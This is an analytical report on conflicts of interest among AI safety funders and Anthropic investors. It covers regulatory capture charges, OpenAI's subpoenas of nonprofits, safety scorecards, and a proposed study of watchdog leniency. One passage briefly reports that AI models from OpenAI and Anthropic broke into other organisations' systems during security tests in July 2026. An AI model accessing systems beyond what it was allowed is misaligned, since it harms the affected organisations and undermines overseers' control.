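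Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told POLITICO that only some companies could cope with licensing, so licensing would entrench the leaders. She was worried about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted Congress from bias, misinformation and copyright, and that this would help every large AI company.

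Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, a think tank whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to Congress. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though RAND said he had no financial interest in the company. His colleague Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing plan to several people and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said that the plan wasn't final and that funders can't influence its conclusions.

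Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller competitors. Horizon said it had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity.

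POLITICO showed that Open Philanthropy had paid for a lot of access to lawmakers. But licensing is a poor example of a rule designed for Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. The experts who wanted licensing were therefore closer to OpenAI's position than to that of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz owned shares.

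Moskovitz had links to Altman too. In 2016 Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The investment gave Altman a reason to want Asana to do well, but no share of OpenAI's profits went to Moskovitz as a result.

### David Sacks and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry gets the government to make rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

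The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Sacks had an interest of his own, since he was a venture capitalist and venture capitalists make money from startups.

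Anthropic did support state regulation. A month earlier it had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But Sacks exaggerated its responsibility. Nonprofits and state legislators had been working on such laws before Anthropic supported any of them. SB 53's strictest requirements also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which very few startups earn.

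### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's version of the charge was mainly about Musk. While defending itself against his lawsuit, it demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Proof that Musk was secretly paying these critics would have supported OpenAI's argument that he was trying to hold back a competitor.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits: Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). OpenAI also subpoenaed individuals, including Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee.

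OpenAI later published its nine requests to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. In others, OpenAI went much further and asked for the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, and all of Encode's documents about SB 53. It reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents about SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and AB 501, which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

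Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had invited questions by filing a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. He described the request for "all" documents about SB 53 as standard wording that lawyers expect to narrow later.

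Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Calvin said OpenAI never answered. Johnston also denied receiving money from Musk and pointed out that the Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

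In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's bid for the company said the court was reconsidering that permission because OpenAI was using it so broadly. Later that month a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the bid and any role Meta had played in it, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. The decision made some of OpenAI's questions harder to pursue, but it didn't settle whether the nonprofits had to name their donors. Kwon said in October that the period for gathering evidence had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

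No public evidence shows that Musk, xAI or Meta paid any of the seven groups to campaign against OpenAI. Musk has funded the Future of Life Institute, but all his known gifts to it predate xAI. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and CANI partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the company said they had named it after the street's old name. OpenAI also complained to California's political ethics regulator that CANI had broken lobbying rules and had hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

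O'Leary's question about competitors' shareholders was reasonable, since Tallinn, a donor to the Future of Life Institute and one of its directors, owns Anthropic shares. But OpenAI's requests to Encode didn't mention Anthropic, Tallinn or Moskovitz. Only the demand for a full list of donors could have revealed money from an Anthropic investor. *Why OpenAI Is Subpoenaing AI Nonprofits*, a reposted newsletter and therefore a weak source, says OpenAI executives also suspected Moskovitz of backing critics.

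Answering the subpoenas took time and money, even for groups with nothing to hide. Encode found lawyers who would work for free. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

OpenAI hasn't always been transparent about its own funding of advocacy. According to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, it founded, funded and directed a coalition whose outside supporters said they didn't know OpenAI was involved. At least two organisations withdrew when they found out. The same rule should apply to the groups OpenAI funds as to its critics, though this doesn't make its questions about those critics illegitimate.

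### Who supported which bill

If safety groups were working for Anthropic, they would probably want roughly the same rules as Anthropic. Three state bills give some evidence of whether they do.

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California; vetoed in September 2024 | Asked for major changes, then gave the amended bill cautious support | Opposed it | The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode co-sponsored it |
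| SB 53, California; signed in September 2025 | Endorsed it | Says it didn't oppose the bill, but asked for a broad exemption | Encode co-sponsored it |
| RAISE Act, New York; signed in December 2025 | Took no official position at first, though Clark criticised the bill; welcomed the final law | Welcomed the final law but wanted a federal one | Encode supported it |

The Center for AI Safety is the best test of this charge, because Open Philanthropy gave it $5.2 million in late 2022, when Moskovitz personally owned Anthropic shares. It's unclear whether Encode has funders linked to Anthropic. Goldman quotes Kwon's complaint that Encode hasn't fully disclosed its funding.

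The California bill SB 1047 is the clearest counterexample to the simple form of the charge. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored a version that also created a new state agency and let the state act against unsafe practices before they caused a disaster. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the agency and greatly limit enforcement before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

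A group with an Anthropic-linked funder asked for stricter rules than Anthropic would accept. OpenAI opposed even the weaker version, though it told employees they could sign a petition in favour. Musk said California should probably pass the bill, which would likely have covered xAI as well as OpenAI.

The RAISE Act, which imposes duties similar to SB 53's, also divided Anthropic from some safety campaigners. When New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark wrote on X that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Both Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke well of it.

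Anthropic and the campaigners agreed most closely on SB 53, so that bill fits the charge best. It is also the bill where OpenAI's own request looks most like an attempt to get favourable rules. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's AI code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. Calvin said the change could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements. OpenAI wouldn't have been the only company to benefit, because Anthropic would also have qualified and others could have joined the EU code.

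These comparisons can't rule out a subtler benefit to Anthropic. A group that demands strict rules can make the company's milder proposals look like a sensible compromise, even if nobody planned it. But that would happen whoever funded the group.

### What a rule must do to favour one company

A rule favours a company if it costs rivals more than it costs the company, and if the company gains enough of the business they lose to more than cover its own costs. Suppose a rule costs Anthropic $20 million a year and causes its rivals to lose business worth $100 million in profit. If Anthropic picks up 30% of that business, it gains $30 million, which leaves it $10 million better off after the cost of the rule. If it picks up 10%, it ends up $10 million worse off.

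Fixed costs favour large companies over small ones. Safety paperwork that costs $10 million takes 0.02% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million. Raji saw this problem in licensing. Levine was thinking of rules that exempt small developers, as SB 53 mostly does. Such rules protect startups while they stay small but add a cost when they become large enough to challenge the leaders.

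It is harder for a rule to help Anthropic against OpenAI, because both companies can easily afford the paperwork. The rule would have to require something that Anthropic already does and OpenAI doesn't. SB 53 hardly does this, since OpenAI was already publishing a safety framework and test results for its major models. The law probably requires a bigger change from xAI, which released Grok 4 without a safety report.

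Export controls on advanced chips do even less to favour one American company over another. Effective altruists tend to support them as a way to limit China's military use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. If the controls slow Chinese developers, OpenAI benefits as well as Anthropic.

Even a small advantage could be valuable to a big shareholder. A rule that raised Anthropic's value by 0.1% would add about $16 million to Tallinn's estimated stake at the offer price. That is too much money to ignore, but it is less than half of what he is giving in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so he would lose money if he made the grants only to get such a rule.

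### Anthropic's $20 million gift

Anthropic has also funded political campaigns itself. Transformer reports that by March 2026 the company had given the campaign group Public First Action $20 million of the eventual $40 million. One of the group's candidates was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York state assembly, so Anthropic's money helped a legislator whose bill Clark had criticised.

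Anthropic's employees had separately given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other candidates. The opposing political group, Leading the Future, has much more money. It had raised more than $100 million from tech investors and AI firms by the time of The Decoder's article.

This gift fits part of the charge better than anything Tallinn or Moskovitz has done, because an AI company paid a group that supports regulating its industry. But Anthropic did it openly, and most of the rules in question would apply to Anthropic too. The gift shows that Anthropic, like its competitors, wants to influence regulation. To show that it wants an unfair advantage, critics would need to point to specific rules that cost its rivals much more.

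### Belief and self-interest

The motives of safety donors are hard to separate because belief and self-interest usually lead them to do the same things. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous and Anthropic is unusually careful might invest in Anthropic, fund safety research and support laws that make other companies more careful, but so might someone who only wanted Anthropic's shares to rise. Moskovitz told POLITICO that his investment and his nonprofit work had the same goal, to make transformative AI safer, but a wish to profit from his investment would also explain his behaviour.

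A better test is whether donors support rules that would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. A limit on how fast a company can increase its computing power would most hurt whichever company was growing fastest. A strict liability law would cost Anthropic more than its rivals if Anthropic's models caused more harm. A donor who cared only about their Anthropic shares would oppose such rules, but one worried about AI might support them.

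Support for a global pause used to be good evidence of this kind, but it has been weaker evidence since June 2026, when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause or slowdown. Support for a pause that applied only to Anthropic would be a clearer test of motives, but even donors who fear AI might oppose such a pause if they thought a less careful company would take the lead.

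## Whether groups with Anthropic-linked funders scrutinise Anthropic less

No published study appears to have tested whether groups with Anthropic-linked funders scrutinise Anthropic less than other groups do. An Anthropic-linked funder is one whose main donor, staff or staff's close relatives own Anthropic shares or did until recently. This includes Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scorecards, public statements and grants show that several groups with such funders criticise Anthropic harshly, but not whether those groups would be harsher with different funders.

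### Three scorecards

Three projects have scored AI companies on safety, and Anthropic came first in all of them. The most recent scores are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

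SaferAI uses a narrower method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores only the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The third scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), puts the most weight on how companies assess risks.

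The table also includes the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute's scores run from 0 to 4.3, and a full letter grade is worth one point.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% |
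| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | – | – |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | – | 1% |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | – |
| G42 | – | – | 24% | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% | 3% |
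| Amazon | – | – | 18% | – |
| NVIDIA | – | – | 16% | – |
| Magic | – | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | – | 10% | – |
| Cohere | – | – | 8% | – |

Tallinn, who owns Anthropic shares, has ties to two of the three raters. He is a director of the Future of Life Institute and, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder. The institute also drew on the other two raters' work, using SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records of the companies' safety research. Its experts did their own grading, but Anthropic's first place on all three scorecards is weaker evidence than it would be if the assessments were fully separate.

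Anthropic already ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's first index, in 2024. It received a C and the other five companies received D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

### How much bias it would take

In the summer 2026 index, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points. If all seven experts had graded every area, and one had always graded Anthropic a full letter too high, Anthropic's score would have risen by one-seventh of a point, or 0.14. It would have taken three such experts to create the whole lead. But some experts skipped areas, so one person could have had more influence than this.

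The institute chose its experts partly because they had no conflicts of interest. One of them, David Krueger, founded Evitable, which Transformer lists with PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic shares. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which has co-sponsored AI safety bills. Neither seems obviously inclined to favour Anthropic. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare the grades given by experts whose employers have Anthropic-linked funders with the grades given by the other experts. The institute could allow that comparison without naming anyone by publishing each grade with a note on the grader's funding.

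Anthropic's lead in SaferAI's ratings is much smaller, at one point, and depends on SaferAI giving equal weight to its four groups of criteria. OpenAI scored higher on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%). Anthropic scored slightly higher on reducing risks (41% to 38%) and much higher on governance (49% to 35%), which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the difference split equally among the other three groups. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, and there is no sign that SaferAI chose them to help Anthropic, but a one-point lead is too small to mean much, whoever funds the ratings.

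SaferAI also had a more direct tie to G42, an Emirati technology company that came third. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

### SaferAI's downgrades

SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score several times, though not every drop is a sign of independence. The first is the best evidence, because SaferAI depended on an Anthropic investor at the time and still penalised Anthropic for a specific decision. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in October 2024, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that the rewrite had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vague descriptions.

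The later drop to about 1.7, or 34%, is harder to interpret because SaferAI had changed what it counted. Its 2024 ratings covered all the documents a company had published, including reports on individual models. By the round that Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered in July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only the frameworks. Anthropic publishes a lot, so it may have lost points just because SaferAI stopped counting some of it. Google DeepMind's score also fell below its 2024 level.

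*Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, and the third may be Anthropic's drop from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in the paper. Meta and xAI also lost a point or two over the same period, so the drop was hardly a criticism of Anthropic in particular.

The paper rates the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, and that update is a better place to check whether it marked Anthropic down for the change.

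### Muehlhauser's list

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy shared a list of the organisation's staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies. A colleague had compiled it because some people doubted that such criticism was common. The list had 32 entries: 29 posts on X from 18 accounts, an essay, an open letter and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, which several grantees had helped to grade. Muehlhauser later cut the list to 30 by withdrawing posts by the journalists Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded their publication, Vox's Future Perfect.

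The list doesn't sort its entries by company, and most are bare links. Three have a clear subject: an essay about Anthropic's research, a 2024 index covering six companies including Anthropic, and an open letter, "Right to Warn", about AI company employees' freedom to raise concerns.

The dates of the posts suggest that many of the others were also about OpenAI. X builds the time of posting into each post's number, so the posts can be dated. Thirteen of the 29 appeared between 17 May and 6 June 2024, and nine more between 25 September and 1 October. Both were bad periods for OpenAI. In May, senior safety researchers resigned and the public learned that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In late September, news broke of its plan to restructure. California's governor also vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 that week, so some of those posts may have been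 about the bill, but OpenAI was probably the main target of the list as a whole.

If so, the list supports two opposite conclusions. It shows Open Philanthropy's grantees openly criticising OpenAI, a powerful AI company, as Muehlhauser wanted to show. But OpenAI was the main rival of Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main funder had invested. Some people in effective altruism worry that ties to Anthropic lead the movement to soften its criticism of Anthropic and be especially harsh on OpenAI, and a list mostly about OpenAI wouldn't reassure them.

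Even a complete breakdown by company couldn't show how often grantees criticise Anthropic, because the list is a convenience sample, made up of examples that were easy to find. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many statements grantees made in total. If they made 60 critical statements about AI companies in 2024, the list includes about half of them, but if they made 3,000, it includes about 1%. The compiler was also looking only for criticism, so the list leaves out praise and silence. Six of the 29 posts came from one person, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which makes the list even less representative of grantees in general.

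The list disproves the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees never criticised AI companies. But all the posts on X date from 2024, so they aren't evidence of how grantees reacted when Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026.

### When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version released on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out commitments about competitors.

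The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments and asks whether it broke promises that others had relied on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the change. He expected some people to be upset but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

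Several groups with past or present ties to Anthropic's investors criticised the company that year. In November the Center for AI Safety, which had received Open Philanthropy money, cited the lost promise in its statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. Mint reports that the center accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win people's trust while quietly retreating from its commitments. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Rivalry may have motivated Babuschkin, but the center wrote the statement, and this is still a clear case of a group attacking Anthropic after receiving money from a funder linked to the company.

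METR made a narrower criticism of Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued in the February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended reading the original, which kept Anthropic's first attempt in public view. METR had relied on confidential material from Anthropic for the review, so it risked annoying a company whose cooperation it needed.

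METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR has since diversified its funding, so its willingness to criticise Anthropic doesn't show how a group that depended on Coefficient would behave.

The Future of Life Institute has also been critical. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a key check on the company after its listing. After the listing, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If Anthropic money was discouraging criticism from the movement, it was not very effective by then, though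 the people who speak out may be those with the least to lose.

### Comparing reactions to Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring, completed in October 2025, is one possible comparison, because critics accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking promises about safety and the public good. The restructuring drew more organised opposition, including from several of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

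But campaigners had good reasons to work harder against OpenAI's restructuring than against Anthropic's new safety policy. Courts and state officials could block or change the restructuring, so a legal brief or public letter might make a difference, whereas Anthropic needed no outside approval for its policy. The restructuring also affected who owned and controlled OpenAI, while Anthropic changed a voluntary promise. Even impartial groups could therefore easily have spent more effort on OpenAI.

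The institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-.

Anthropic got a better grade after dropping its promise, while Google DeepMind got a worse one after a similar retreat. Favouritism is one possible explanation, but there are others. The grade covers the whole framework, and the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic's framework with being comparatively detailed and committing the company to third-party audits. Meta's grade also rose despite a similar retreat, and the panel had gained a new member.

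The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse its retreat on pausing. It made a similar demand of Google DeepMind, but not in its main recommendations to OpenAI or Meta. So for the same conduct, the institute criticised Anthropic more strictly than OpenAI but graded it more generously. A study that looked only at the grades or only at the written criticism would be misleading.

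In July 2026 the public learned that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The conduct was similar and the news came within weeks, but groups' responses to the incidents are hard to compare. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to help investigate, so those two groups had more to publish about OpenAI. The incidents also differed in scale. Counting statements would therefore make even a neutral group look harder on OpenAI.

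The summer index added an indicator for how companies respond to major safety incidents, but its evidence ended in June, before either company's disclosure. The institute publishes the index twice a year, and the next edition may provide a fairer test because the experts should be judging both companies' July incidents by the same standard.

### Grants to groups that want a halt

Tallinn seems more willing than Moskovitz to fund Anthropic's strongest opponents, even though Tallinn still owns his Anthropic shares and Moskovitz gave up any personal profit from his in early 2025. If owning shares made donors unwilling to fund these opponents, Tallinn should be the less willing of the two.

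| Group seeking a halt or pause | Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Moskovitz and Tuna, or Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Has funded it, according to its director, Holly Elmore | Turned it down in 2023, according to Elmore |
| MIRI | Tallinn has given to it | No documented reason for or against a recent grant |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it and is a director | Gave $1 million about a decade ago |

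A comparison of only two donors is thin evidence, but it suggests that the donors' views about what works matter more than their shares. Funding protests fits Tallinn's efforts to restrict AI companies from outside, while Open Philanthropy has put more money into research, evaluation and people who work with governments or companies.

The couple's gift to the Future of Life Institute came before Anthropic existed, as did Tallinn's early gifts to MIRI, so these gifts can't be used to test the theory.

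The funders' reasons are mostly private. Open Philanthropy hasn't published its side of the dispute with Elmore. It has also faced second-hand complaints that it made public campaigning for AI safety harder because it feared harming Anthropic. These allegations don't include a named case, and people in the field have asked for examples.

Grant databases aren't enough to establish whether funders are biased, because they normally list only successful applications. A group that received nothing may never have applied, or it may have been rejected on its merits or because of bias. Anyone looking for bias would need to know how many groups applied and how strong their proposals were.

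Even then, so few groups campaign for a halt that chance could explain a large gap in acceptance rates. Suppose a funder accepts 20% of applications from evaluators and one of ten from groups that want a halt. If the funder gave every application the same 20% chance, it would still accept one or none of the ten about 38% of the time.

Moskovitz's transfer of his shares offers another possible test. If concern for his personal profit explains the refusals, Coefficient should have become more open to such groups after early 2025. A researcher with access to its applications could check whether it did. If it didn't, that would count against the personal-profit explanation, but it wouldn't rule out other links to Anthropic, such as friendships or the nonprofit that now owns the shares.

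### Whether Anthropic simply behaves better

Suppose a researcher found that Coefficient's grantees criticised OpenAI twice as often as Anthropic. Funding might have made them lenient towards Anthropic, or OpenAI might have done twice as many things worth criticising. The second possibility is a confounder, because it would produce the same pattern as the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The scorecards seem to support the idea that Anthropic behaves better, but citing them to defend the raters would be circular, because two of the three raters have ties to an Anthropic investor. Facts that anyone can check without relying on a rater's judgement are more useful. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which was less open than publishing one.

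The confounder could also hide leniency. Anthropic has promised more than most of its competitors, so critics have more promises to hold it to. xAI, for example, can't be criticised for breaking a promise to pause, because it never made one. A company with a reputation for safety may therefore attract more criticism than it deserves compared with its rivals, and lenient groups might only bring that criticism down to a normal level.

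### A study that could separate the two

A study can deal with the confounder by including groups without Anthropic-linked funders, because they are reacting to the same conduct. Let *A* be the number of critical statements a set of groups makes about Anthropic and *O* the number it makes about OpenAI. Using *L* for groups with Anthropic-linked funders and *U* for the others, the measure of interest is

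*R* = (*A*<sub>L</sub> / *O*<sub>L</sub>) ÷ (*A*<sub>U</sub> / *O*<sub>U</sub>).

For example, suppose linked groups criticise Anthropic 12 times and OpenAI 30 times, while unlinked groups criticise Anthropic 20 times and OpenAI 40 times. The linked groups' ratio is 0.4 and the unlinked groups' is 0.5, so *R* is 0.8. This means the linked groups criticise Anthropic 20% less than they would at the unlinked groups' ratio. Someone who looked only at the linked groups would find that they criticised Anthropic 60% less than OpenAI, and might attribute the whole difference to funding.

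If Anthropic's conduct improved and everyone criticised it half as often as a result, both ratios would halve and *R* would stay the same. *R* therefore distinguishes leniency from good behaviour, as long as both sets of groups react to conduct in the same way.

The example has 102 statements, which isn't nearly enough. The standard error of the logarithm of *R* is roughly

√(1/*A*<sub>L</sub> + 1/*O*<sub>L</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>U</sub> + 1/*O*<sub>U</sub>),

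or 0.44 here. The 95% range for *R* then runs from about 0.34 to 1.9, so the linked groups might be a third as critical as expected or nearly twice as critical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% reduction, the study would need about 3,000 statements in the same proportions. A few hundred would be enough to detect a reduction by half. In practice it would need more, because statements from the same group are not independent of each other. The field may therefore be too small for anyone to detect mild leniency, even if it exists.

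If the comparison included only Anthropic and OpenAI, *R* would fall whether linked groups were too soft on Anthropic or too hard on OpenAI. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta would help to distinguish these two causes.

Researchers should choose the events before looking at any reactions, and match them by type, harm, timing and press coverage. The four companies' retreats from their pause promises would be a good set. For each event, the researchers would record whether each group responded within, say, 30 days, because a cautious group may say nothing instead of something mild, and a collection of published criticism would miss that.

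The people scoring the statements shouldn't know which company or group they are reading about. An assistant could replace "Anthropic" with "the company" and "Claude" with "the model", and two scorers could then independently rate how severe the criticism is and record whether it calls for binding rules. Some details would still reveal the company, such as a mention of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The scorers should therefore guess the company after each statement, and the blinding has failed if they usually guess right.

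Deciding which groups count as linked would be difficult. METR is linked to Open Philanthropy through an old grant to its predecessor. The Alignment Research Center also received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2022, though it reportedly avoided the funder's money for a period because of conflicts of interest. A label of linked or unlinked would hide these details, so a better measure would be the share of each group's recent income that came from Anthropic-linked funders.

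The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, might be a useful unlinked group. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West explained that Anthropic's old policy had meant stopping if the company couldn't control what it was building. The researchers would first have to check the institute's funders. They would also need unlinked groups with similar concerns to the linked ones, since an organisation that mostly campaigns about jobs or surveillance might react differently to a safety policy regardless of its own funders.

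The biggest remaining difficulty is that a donor who likes Anthropic may pick groups that already like it, which could put *R* below 1 even if the money changed nobody's mind. Following the same groups over time would help separate this selection effect from influence. If a group's criticism of Anthropic became milder after its first Anthropic-linked grant, and hadn't been getting milder before, influence would be a better explanation. Both effects could weaken scrutiny, but they have different remedies.

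Researchers could use the same method to test whether the OpenAI Foundation's grantees become gentler towards OpenAI, or whether groups that have taken Musk's money are gentler towards xAI. If they found that groups were lenient only towards Anthropic, that would be a serious finding about Anthropic, but if the same happened with every company, the problem would be with this kind of funding in general.

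An experiment could control for differences in companies' actual conduct. Researchers could send staff at many safety groups a description of an invented incident, with the company's name chosen at random, and ask how serious it was and whether they would criticise it publicly. If the name affected answers differently in groups with and without Anthropic-linked funders, Anthropic's real conduct could explain the difference only through its reputation, since the incident would be identical. However, people might be more willing to criticise a company in a survey than when a real funder is watching.

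Neither design would fully capture the effect of donations that haven't been made, because even the unlinked groups can hope for money from Anthropic's founders or employees. If that hope has made every group more cautious about criticising Anthropic, a study could find no difference between the two sets of groups even though Anthropic faces less criticism than it should.

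## Whether an interest meant for charity still biases judgement

The donors' main defence is that they won't keep the money. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares bring him no personal benefit, Tallinn's policy is to spend his proceeds on AI safety, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep these commitments, greed is a poor explanation for any bias they have, but a philanthropist can want a share price to rise as much as any other investor.

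### A hypothetical $5 billion holding

Suppose a philanthropy holds $5 billion of an AI company's shares and will give all of it away. It also funds a watchdog, which publishes a report that cuts the company's share price by 1%. The philanthropy now has $50 million less for future grants. That could easily exceed the watchdog's whole budget. Redwood Research, for comparison, spent $2.9 million in 2024.

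The example is invented, but the size of the holding is realistic. Outside estimates imply that the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's shares held Anthropic stock worth between $4 billion and $12 billion at the listing valuation.

Few reports would move the price of a large company by 1%. If a harsh report had a 1 in 50 chance of doing so, its expected cost to the philanthropy would be $1 million, still more than twice the annual budget PauseAI US projected.

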